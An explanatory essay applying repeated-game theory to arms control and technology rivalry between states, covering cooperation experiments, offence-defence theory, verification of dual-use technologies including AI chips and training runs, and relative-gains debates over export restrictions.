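Experiments partly support him. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length with games of the same expected length that ended at random, and found significantly more cooperation in the latter. But according to Dal Bó and Fréchette, the hallmark of fixed-length games is a collapse of cooperation near the end, rather than defection from the start. If states behave similarly, a fixed term endangers the last years of an agreement much more than the first.

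### Tit-for-tat and false alarms

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments to find good strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette count 14 participants in the first, all game theorists, who wrote strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. The second attracted 62 entries, some from readers of personal computer magazines. In the second tournament, each round had a 0.99654 chance of being followed by another, so a game had an even chance of lasting more than 200 rounds.

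Anatol Rapoport won both times with *tit-for-tat*, which holds back in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent within a match, but it won on total points because it did well with cooperative entries and lost little to aggressive ones. Another strategy might have won against different entrants. Dal Bó and Fréchette also point out that a successful strategy need not be one that people commonly use.

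Tit-for-tat punishes less than grim trigger does, so it needs a higher *δ* to sustain restraint. A state that races once against tit-for-tat and then returns to restraint gains T − R immediately and loses R − S in the next round. To deter this, *δ* must be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 0.67 here, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger.

Both strategies work badly when states make mistakes. Under grim trigger, one false alarm ends the agreement forever. Under tit-for-tat, a state that wrongly thinks its rival has raced will race in reply, and the two will then take turns racing, with an average payoff of 2.5 a round instead of 3. Another mistake can restore restraint or lead both to race at once.

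If the two sides are as likely to mistake racing for restraint as restraint for racing, in the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average a payoff of 2.25, however rare the mistakes are. If they sometimes mistake restraint for racing but never the reverse, they end up racing permanently. The second case is probably more realistic for intelligence services that would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real threat.

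Under a more forgiving strategy, a player overlooks some apparent violations or returns to restraint after a short punishment. To test whether people adopt such strategies, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had a computer reverse players' choices, usually with a probability of one in eight. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that many players became more lenient or forgiving, and that some waited for more than one defection before punishing.

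However, forgiveness weakens deterrence. If both states adopt grim trigger but ignore the first violation, a cheater can race for two rounds before the other retaliates, and the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.71. A state that knows its first violation will go unpunished may also commit that one and then stop. With better information about its rival, a state has less need to tolerate violations in order to avoid punishing an innocent rival.

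### What people do when the game repeats

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, subjects knew the chance that each round would lead to another, which served as the discount factor. They played many games, usually with different partners. The table gives the survey's statistical estimates of how often subjects would choose restraint in the first round with payoffs equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, restraint can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one third.

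| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to how long the game is likely to continue, but experienced players respond strongly. This is good evidence that the theory describes what people learn to do. It is less clear that it describes governments, which can't learn by going through many arms races with different rivals, though they can study other states' experience.

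Meeting the discount-factor condition is not enough to produce cooperation either. By the seventh game, subjects chose restraint 14% of the time where it could not be an equilibrium and only 49% of the time where it could.

Part of the reason is that S is missing from the condition. The formula covers a state that already expects its rival to hold back, and such a state doesn't worry about S. A state that is unsure has to compare whole strategies. With the original payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and a discount factor of 0.75, the totals over the whole game are:

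| | B uses grim trigger | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **A always races** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Repetition has removed the incentive to exploit a cooperative rival and turned the game into a stag hunt, with a trust threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If S falls from 0 to −15, the discount-factor condition doesn't change, but A's payoff for trusting a rival that always races drops from 3 to −12 and the threshold rises to 0.8. One experiment in the survey used payoffs equivalent to these, and cooperation stayed very low. Across the survey, high rates of cooperation appeared only where restraint was the better choice even for a player with serious doubts about the other.

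Experience changes these doubts. Subjects whose partner cooperated at the start of one game were about 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next, which they usually played with a different partner.

Players in repeated games seem to cooperate mainly out of calculation. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let players choose one action if the round was the last and another if it was not, and players were more likely to defect in the last round. Dal Bó and Fréchette also found no robust evidence that altruism or patience, as measured in individuals, systematically affects cooperation in these games. This is mildly good news for rival governments, since they don't have to like each other for restraint to work.

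### What states can do about it

Oye argues that states can make cooperation more likely by changing the payoffs, lengthening the "shadow of the future" (the influence of later rounds on present choices) and reducing the number of players. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), divide the shadow of the future into four factors: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about others' actions, and quick feedback when those actions change. Reliable information prevents false alarms, and quick feedback makes *k* small.

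Cooperation is easier to sustain when the stakes are similar from round to round, because one unusually large temptation can break an agreement that would otherwise hold. At a discount factor of 0.75, a state that cheats loses 2 in every later round, which is worth 6 now. This loss outweighs the ordinary gain from cheating, which is 2 (5 instead of 3). But if a sudden opportunity raises T to 13 for one round, the gain is 10 and the state cheats. This is a reason to divide a large arms reduction into small steps, so that neither side ever stands to gain much by stopping halfway.

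More players make punishment harder. A state may not know who cheated, and it may leave the burden of retaliating to others. It also can't easily direct a punishment such as renewed racing at the guilty state alone, because innocent members will feel threatened too. Conditions were unusually good in Fearon's Cold War example, where only two states had to keep to the arrangement and each could deter attacks on its spy satellites by implicitly threatening to shoot down the other's.

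### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

Even when repetition makes an agreement enforceable, the states have to choose its terms. A two-by-two game leaves out this problem because it gives each state only one way to cooperate. A real arms treaty could set many limits that both sides would prefer to no treaty, but the two sides will disagree about which is best.

Fearon models cooperation in two stages. First, two states choose between two possible agreements, and each state prefers a different one. Each holds out for the one it prefers and forgoes the benefits of an agreement until one of them gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms.

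A longer future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. Favourable terms are worth more if they will last longer, and a state that values next year almost as much as this one loses little by waiting. In one of Fearon's examples, the better terms are worth 20% more than the worse ones, and each state discounts the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the states take a year on average to agree. His formula implies that they would take two years at a discount rate of 5%, and that the expected delay grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

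A state that is holding out for better terms looks much like one in deadlock. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could have reached with the Soviet Union. Fearon replies that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to give way first. In a memo of June 1955, Dulles argued that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return.

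The memo supports Fearon's reading of Dulles, but Dulles did not speak for the whole government. The military chiefs may well have been in deadlock, as Evangelista argues. The distinction matters because a state that is only holding out might accept better terms now.

Fearon also expects states to negotiate seriously only when they think they could enforce an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union spent six years discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the main obstacles were how many on-site inspections to allow and how to conduct them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was sure that inspectors would spy. In 1963 they settled for a limited ban that required no inspections, because each side could easily detect the other's atmospheric tests and resume its own. Satellites later made it possible to count missiles, and the argument in the SALT I talks shifted to which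 missiles to count and how many each side could have.

Anyone who studies only serious negotiations will tend to find little fear of cheating and a lot of haggling, because negotiations in which the fear of cheating was overwhelming never became serious.

Fearon's result about delay is less secure than his point about enforcement. The states in his model can choose between only two agreements. When states can propose any compromise and know each other's preferences, standard bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. When they don't know each other's preferences, the models can predict either immediate agreement or delay. His evidence is a broad comparison between border disputes and civil wars, whose settlements people expect to last and which often continue for years, and joint interventions in currency markets, which governments agree on quickly. But territory and control of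 a state are also worth much more than a currency intervention, so the higher stakes could explain the difference instead of the shadow of the future.

### When one side can win outright

A threat to retaliate deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to carry it out. Some technologies might give whoever gets them first an advantage that the other side could never reverse.

Suppose that one round of cheating has a probability *w* of winning a permanent prize worth 10 a round. If the attempt fails, the rival finds out and both sides race forever, for 1 each. With T, R and P as before, a cheater gets 5 at once and then an average of 10*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 9*w*, in every later round. Restraint is at least as good when *δ* is at least

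2 / (4 − 9*w*)

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. The required discount factor is 0.5 when *w* is zero, 0.65 when *w* is 0.1 and 0.91 when *w* is 0.2. It reaches 1 when *w* is 2/9, or about 22%. Beyond that point no amount of patience is enough, because an average later round is worth more than 3 to a state that has cheated.

When *w* is above 2/9, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient state values a permanent prize more. If *w* is 0.5, cheating is worth 4.5 more than restraint at a discount factor of 0.5, and 24.5 more at 0.9.

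Slow detection is also more dangerous here than in the ordinary repeated game. Suppose each round of secret racing gives a cheater a 10% chance of winning. A cheater caught after two rounds has had a 19% chance of winning, and one caught after three has had a 27% chance. Two very patient states could sustain restraint if detection took two rounds, but not if it took three.

The 2/9 figure depends on invented payoffs, and the model leaves out the chance that one side wins during the open race that follows a failed attempt. If that race were likely to end in disaster for both, P would be lower and restraint would be easier to sustain. If the loser could catch up after a few years, the prize would not be permanent and the threat of retaliation would deter more. The result therefore applies only to a technology whose first owner could keep its advantage for a very long time.

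The likely winner could promise to share the prize to save the agreement, but once it had won, nobody could punish it for breaking that promise. Fearon sees the same difficulty in civil wars, where a faction that takes control of the state can eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them with a single defection. Tit-for-tat can't enforce a power-sharing agreement under these conditions. Scholars of international relations call this a *commitment problem*, because a state cannot bind itself in advance not to exploit power it will have later.

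Fearon and Robert Powell have used commitment problems to explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 10 a year. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the territory is worth 100 in total, and a war would cost each side 10. B is building a weapon that will cut A's chance of winning a war for all of the territory from 60% this year to 20% from next year on. A can expect 60 − 10, or 50, from fighting now. If A waits, B will have to offer it only 10 next year, which is all that A could then expect from a war. Even if B gives A all of this year's income from the territory, peace is worth only 10 + 0.9 × 10, or 19, to A.

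A therefore attacks, although both states would have done better with a permanent division of 60 for A and 40 for B. B can offer that division, but A has no reason to believe that B will respect it once the weapon is ready. If the two states cared less about the future, they would not fight. With a discount factor of 0.5, the territory is worth only 20, and a war now would bring A 2, while this year's income alone is worth 10.

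## How do a technology's own properties change the game?

In the last example, war followed from how far B's weapon would cut A's chance of winning. Technologies differ greatly in properties like this, and Jervis used these differences to explain why the security dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. He began with the four payoffs. Restraint becomes easier when R or S rises and when T or P falls, and in a stag hunt each of these changes lowers the trust threshold.

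Jervis thinks S, the payoff for cooperating when the other side defects, matters most. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was surrounded by sea and had little fear of revolution at home, so it could wait for an aggressor to show his intentions before opposing him. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so if it waited until an aggressor's aims were clear, it might have been too late to respond. Metternich, who ran Austria's foreign policy, therefore claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs, which made those states less secure.

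A state can also raise its rival's S. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both superpowers would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. A government that expects its missiles to survive has less reason to launch them in a panic, though it is also harder to coerce.

Lowering P, the payoff from mutual racing, helps cooperation only up to a point. Once mutual racing is the worst outcome for each state, the game is chicken, and a state can win concessions by threatening to wreck the arrangement, as Charles de Gaulle did with the European Common Market. T, the payoff from racing while the other state holds back, depends partly on whether a state can turn extra weapons into territory or influence. If it can't, it gains little from being the only one to have them.

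### Attack, defence and four worlds

A single technology can change several payoffs at once. Jervis defines offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Conquest is then quick and profitable, which raises T, the payoff from defecting while the other side cooperates. A state that falls behind may also lose before it can catch up, which lowers S, the payoff from cooperating while the other side defects. When defence has the advantage, T falls and S rises.

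Jervis splits this advantage into a question about money and a question about timing. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the answer is 50 cents and A spends an extra $100 million, B can restore its safety for $50 million. Even if A treats that as a new threat, it needs only $25 million more. The sums keep shrinking, and the total never passes $200 million. If offsetting each dollar took $1.20, the replies would grow to $120 million, then $144 million, and the race would have no natural end.

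With the forces both sides already have, a state may do better to strike first than to absorb the other's blow. When that is true, a crisis can start a war that neither side wanted.

It also matters whether observers can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. If they can, a state can protect itself without appearing to race. Peaceful states can recognise one another, they get some warning when a rival starts buying weapons for attack, and they can agree to ban those weapons alone. Jervis combines this with the offence-defence balance to get four possible worlds:

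| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | A security dilemma, but a mild one. Jervis thinks most of history was closest to this. |
| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get warning of it. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy weapons for attack. |

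Europe before 1914 arguably belongs in two cells of this table, one for what its leaders believed and one for what their technology made possible. The leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected whoever attacked first to have the advantage in the next war. They also saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend, so they acted as if their world were doubly dangerous. Trenches and machine guns soon gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood the technology they already had, Germany and France could both have secured their frontiers with strong defences, and Europe would have been doubly stable.

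Anyone applying the theory to a new technology therefore has to judge both what the technology permits and what governments believe it permits, which were nearly opposite in 1914.

### Can anyone tell attack from defence?

Critics of the theory object that nobody can measure the offence-defence balance reliably, and Jervis largely concedes this. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the first analyses concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence. Further study cast doubt on this conclusion, and five years after the war Jervis could not reach a firm judgement. Governments have less evidence before a war, so they are unlikely to be able to settle the question then.

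Another objection is that most weapons can be used for both attack and defense. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its troops. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once fortifications kept France out of Germany.

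The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied to such arguments that practical people can see when something lies well to one side of a line, even if the line cannot be drawn precisely. Forts and fixed guns cannot occupy another country, and weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always for attack.

Jervis also suggests asking who would still want a weapon if the other side did not have it. Tanks can be used for defense, and French tanks could have halted the German invasion of 1940. But France would not have needed tanks if Germany had none, whereas Germany would have needed them to break through the French lines even if France had none.

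These replies show that the distinction holds for some weapons, but they do little to solve the problem of measuring the balance. Jervis also accepts that nobody could have drawn the distinction for most of the weapons in Europe between 1871 and 1914.

Nuclear weapons also reverse the usual roles of offensive and defensive weapons. A submarine-launched missile that can destroy cities but not the rival's submarines helps to preserve the status quo, because its owner can credibly use it only in retaliation. Anti-missile defences over cities could let their owner attack without fearing retaliation, which was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences.

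### When checking reveals too little or too much

A rival that sees a dual-use technology first has to work out whether it is a weapon. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost every military technology has some civilian use, so the label "dual-use" explains little by itself. They instead rate each technology on two properties.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on a technology's physical features, how much its military and civilian development overlap, how states deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated, while expensive ones with a few special uses are "niche".

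Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect. If a photograph of a factory doesn't show what the factory makes, the rival needs better intelligence or inspectors inside. Integration determines what else those inspectors will learn. Inspectors checking a drone factory for armed drones also see how the country could build its other drones, which would help an enemy choose targets and a competitor copy designs. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Andrew Coe and Vaynman had already modelled this conflict between transparency and security, and the newer work attributes part of it to the technology.

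The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how the two properties combine. With the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), restraint requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 if cheating is detected after one round, but about 0.79 if detection takes three. An agreement between two states with a discount factor of 0.75 therefore holds if satellites detect cheating after one round, but fails if the technology is so hard to distinguish that they need three. Inspectors could cut the delay back to one round, but the secrets they learn lower each side's payoff in every round of the agreement, including any round in which that side cheats.

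- If this cost is 0.5, T falls to 4.5 and R to 2.5. The required discount factor is 0.57, and the agreement holds.
- If the cost is 1.5, T falls to 3.5 and R to 1.5. The required discount factor is 0.8, and the agreement fails again.

In the last case, both states would still prefer restraint under inspection, with a payoff of 1.5 a round, to a race with a payoff of 1. But cheating takes too long to discover without inspectors, and inspection leaves the agreement with too little value for the states to protect it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone".

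They tested the idea on every kind of weapon and weapon platform that they could identify in the modern era, 24 technologies in all. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 episodes:

| | Niche | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Inspection is risky, but states can often do without it. |
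| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Inspection is usually necessary, but states can tolerate it. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970. The dead zone. |

The only agreement found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention. For technologies that were highly integrated but easy to distinguish, states reached eight agreements without mutual inspection. In other agreements, they confined inspectors to particular ports, zones or periods.

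The histories of rockets and satellites are better evidence than these totals, because the rivals stayed the same while the technologies changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme as for its nuclear missiles. The United States would not freeze missile numbers without inspecting both, and the Soviet Union refused inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

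A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Inspections might have settled such doubts, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could expose sensitive military and civilian information. The two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalled, so poor relations cannot easily explain the difference.

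The rest of the evidence is weaker, because Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies on two scales they devised themselves, and some of the ratings are debatable. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as niche weapons whose civilian counterparts are everywhere in the economy. But they put chemical technology among the niche cases, because of its narrow military role, and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. The different ratings fit the outcomes, since the 1993 chemical treaty has inspections and the biological one does not.

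They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because nobody can properly verify compliance with it. Both a missing agreement and a weak one would then count as evidence for the dead zone, which makes that part of the theory hard to refute.

### Battleships

Battleships were part of a large navy and shipbuilding industry, but their heavy guns, thick armour, powerful engines and special construction methods made them hard to mistake for cargo ships. Governments could therefore check each other's compliance with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 through their own intelligence services, without inspectors. The treaty limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3.

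Jervis sees the treaty as an attempt to give both Japan and the United States the advantage of defence. Japan's fleet would be too small to defeat the American fleet anywhere except near Japan. The United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands, so an American fleet attacking Japan would have no protected bases on the way. Small differences in the ratio between the fleets mattered. At the London conference of 1930, Japan asked for 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers instead of 60%, and its spokesman said that 60% would leave the United States able to attack. American naval officers agreed that this ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters.

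By the time of this argument, the competition had moved to cruisers. The 1922 treaty had not limited the numbers of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and Japan could use these ships to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the ocean. Limiting one weapon reduces the gain from racing to build it, but also gives each side a reason to build the nearest substitute.

The arrangement also depended on Japan's aims. Once Japan wanted Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, it could no longer tolerate American bases in the Philippines, because forces there could cut the sea routes to those colonies. After that, no ratio of battleships could have made both countries secure.

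### Biological weapons

A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug and vaccine organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

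Other governments had suspicions long before that, but suspicion is a poor basis for retaliation. If proof takes twenty years and a state's yearly discount factor is 0.9, the state weights payoffs after that delay by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Retaliation then deters cheating only if the yearly gain from cheating (T − R) is less than about an eighth of T − P.

The United States joined the convention despite this weakness. It may have done so because it expected little benefit from biological weapons and could deter an attack with nuclear ones, so its T was low and its S was tolerable. A state in that position can forgo the weapons without knowing what its rival is doing. If so, the states that complied hardly needed the convention, and it did not stop a state that wanted the weapons.

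Governments later tried to add a verification system and failed. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) notes that they disagreed about commercial secrets, research on defences against biological attack, and export controls. Daley thinks the technology's physical structure made these disputes harder to settle but was not the only cause of the failure.

### Enriched uranium

Enriched uranium is just as ambiguous. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5% and a bomb needs about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. The CIA warned in 1957 that a country with a sizeable civilian nuclear programme would need relatively little further investment to start making weapons.

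Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 provides for inspections, which the biological convention lacks. States without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that they use it peacefully. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept these inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity.

In their example, West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use the agency's inspectors to steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no security concerns beyond the civilian nuclear programme. They also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. The inspectors' access therefore partly benefited West Germany and raised R.

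Inspectors can verify how a state is using its uranium, but the state could still use it differently later. The more enriched uranium a state legally accumulates, the faster it could attempt a *breakout*, a secret or sudden advance by a party to an agreement. Inspections then prevent a bomb only if they leave a long enough *response window*, the time others have to act before the advance becomes decisive.

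### AI chips, model training and model use

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and both armies and companies are likely to use AI for almost everything. They also rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but they left both out of their data because neither is a weapon in itself and states had so far had little to gain from limiting them. The ratings therefore don't show that an agreement on computing would fail. Chips, model training and the use of finished models also leave very different physical traces.

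An AI chip is a specialised processor for training and running models. Looking at a chip doesn't reveal whether it serves a hospital or a weapons laboratory, but a treaty that capped each side's total number of chips would not need to distinguish between the two. Rivals would need to be able to count the chips, which is somewhat easier because, as Daley points out, advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which also makes export controls possible, and large clusters need conspicuous amounts of power and cooling.

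Chips are harder to count than battleships because they are small and easy to move. The Washington Naval Treaty could also limit battleships while leaving merchant ships alone, but a limit on all advanced chips would restrict hospitals and businesses as well as armies. That would lower R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, for both sides.

Training builds a model by adjusting it to large amounts of data. Daley considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Such a rule would not depend on what the model is for. A very large run is also fairly visible and produces evidence before the model is finished.

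It is hard to check that a training run stayed below the limit. Inspectors might want to see chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training itself. A rival could learn from these how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Training therefore seems to lie at the edge of the dead zone, since its scale is easier to observe than its purpose but close inspection reveals a great deal.

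Daley's proposed remedy is to design monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying and lets that state check what else has leaked. He admits that nobody has shown this to work against a determined government. He also gives a good reason to doubt that better technology will solve the problem. Analysis that helps a monitor find a hidden training run also helps it extract secrets from harmless-looking records, so a state facing a more capable monitor may agree to share less.

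Use is the hardest of the three to limit. The same finished model can write advertisements or help plan a military operation, and its owner can copy it to many places. Some models can also gain abilities without another training run, by doing more computation when they answer a question. Daley acknowledges that a limit on training would miss this. Model use is well inside what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone.

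A 2023 paper suggested that states might do better to limit how rivals use AI than which AI systems they possess. States would then watch for prohibited acts, such as a particular kind of attack, without needing to see the system that carried them out. The paper notes that they could respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for harms a state can survive, but it is a poor defence against a rival that could win outright with one violation.

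Vaynman and Volpe later proposed changing the technology's properties. Their proposal appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on competition over AI that could match people at most important tasks. They want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would enforce standards to make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

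A watermark identifies only the systems whose owners apply it, and a cheating state could do military work on an unmarked civilian system. Separate hardware would be a more convincing sign of military use if military AI needed it to work well, as battleships needed heavy guns and armour. If ordinary chips did the job equally well, the difference would last only as long as both sides chose to respect it.

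## When do states withhold a technology from a rival?

A state that leads in a strategic technology can refuse to sell it to a rival, which slows the rival without requiring any agreement. The refusal costs the state money, and a government that cared only about its own income would rarely accept that cost. Governments accept it largely because they also care about *relative gains*, meaning how much they gain compared with the rival.

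### Adding the rival's lead to the payoffs

A simple formula adds this concern to a payoff table. A state values each outcome at

own payoff − *k* × (rival's payoff − own payoff)

where *k* is the weight it gives to the rival's lead. (This *k* has nothing to do with the number of rounds a cheater can race undetected.) If the state is ahead, the bracket is negative and the outcome is worth more to it than its own payoff alone.

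In a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, mutual restraint and mutual racing each give the two states equal payoffs, so R and P don't change when each state also gives weight *k* to the gap between its payoff and its rival's. A state that races alone gets 3 while its rival gets 1, so T becomes 3 + 2*k* and S becomes 1 − 2*k*.

| *k* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Stag hunt, trust threshold 0.5 |
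| 0.3 | 3.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | Stag hunt, trust threshold 0.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Once *k* exceeds 0.5, T is larger than R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation becomes harder even at lower values of *k*, because the trust threshold in this game is 0.5 + *k*. Two states that care only mildly about their relative position already need much more confidence in each other to cooperate.

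If the game repeats, states can sustain restraint even when *k* is large. Grim trigger sustains it at any discount factor of at least 0.33 when *k* is 1, and at least 0.82 when *k* is 5. Agreement becomes impossible only if the states care about nothing except their position. T is then worth 2, S is worth −2, and R and P are both worth zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss and mutual restraint is no better than mutual racing.

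### Grieco, Snidal and Powell

The formula comes from a dispute over whether repeated games had made Axelrod, Keohane and other scholars too hopeful about cooperation between states. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) replied that they had misunderstood how anarchy discourages cooperation. In his view, a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that benefits its partners more, even if its own gain is large, because the partners may use their new strength against it.

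Lieshout (1992) noticed in *Neo-institutional realism* that this claim doesn't match Grieco's formula. Suppose an agreement would bring A 25 and B 60. According to the claim, A refuses because B gains 35 more. But if *k* is 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, to A under the formula, so A accepts. A refuses only if *k* is above about 0.71. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignores the consequences of refusing. A state facing destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more, because refusing would be worse.

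Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but showed that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. As a rough illustration, suppose an agreement gives A 25 and B 60, a third state, C, gains nothing, and A compares its gain with the average of its rivals' gains. That average is 30, so A is only 5 behind and refuses only if *k*, the weight it puts on falling behind, is above 5. With a second bystander, the average falls to 20, so A is ahead and accepts at any value of *k*.

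Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the original game was not a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt above fits this finding only while *k* is small. A research summary in CORDIS, the European Union's database of projects it funds, disputes his result for public goods with many participants because only two states cooperate in his model. The summary relies on a master's dissertation, and Snidal published a further proof of his result in 1993, so the objection is not strong. For strategic technologies, the bigger limitation is that often only two states are close to the lead, and Snidal largely agrees with Grieco about two-state cases.

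Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) drops *k*. The states in its model care only about their own payoffs, but one may later use its gains to attack the other. Suppose A and B each hold territory worth 100, and the winner of a war takes all of it. If they are equally strong, each wins half the time, so neither gains by fighting. An agreement that brings A 25 and B 60 makes B stronger and raises its chance of winning to 70%.

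- If war costs each side 20, B expects 140 − 20, or 120, from attacking, and it attacks. A ends up with 25 from the agreement and an average of 40 from the war. It would have had 100 without the agreement, so it refuses.
- If war costs each side 50, B expects only 90 and stays at peace. A keeps its 100 and gains 25, so it accepts the same agreement, although B still gains more than twice as much.

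The example leaves out the possibility that B merely threatens to attack, but it still shows that concern about a rival's gains depends on whether the rival could turn them into usable force. This explains better than a fixed *k* why a government might sell a rival wheat but not missile guidance. The concern is also harder to measure for a new technology, because nobody yet knows how much force it will provide.

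### When several countries can sell

Refusing to sell a technology to a rival achieves little if the rival can buy it elsewhere, so a state usually needs other suppliers to refuse as well. The suppliers are then in a separate game, in which restraint means not selling and racing means selling.

Suppose two allied countries make the same machine. Each would earn 3 by selling it to a common adversary, and each sale, by either of them, makes both less safe. The payoffs depend on how much harm a country thinks each sale does to it:

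| Harm from each sale | T | R | P | S | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −5 | −4 | Refuse, whatever the ally does |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Sell, though both would prefer a joint refusal (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Sell, and prefer that both sell (deadlock) |

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) sorts the problems of joint economic sanctions in a similar way. If both countries put the harm at 4, their interests *coincide* and each refuses without being asked. If both put it at 2, they have a problem of *coadjustment*: each will refuse only if it can rely on the other to do the same. That requires a way to check each other's exports and some risk that cheating will end the arrangement.

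If one country puts the harm at 4 and its ally puts it at 1, they face a *coercion* problem. The first country will refuse to sell whatever the ally does, so the ally can sell alone and get 2. To change the ally's mind, the first country must offer or threaten something worth more than 2. This can be worthwhile for the first country, because its payoff would rise from −4 to zero if the ally refused too.

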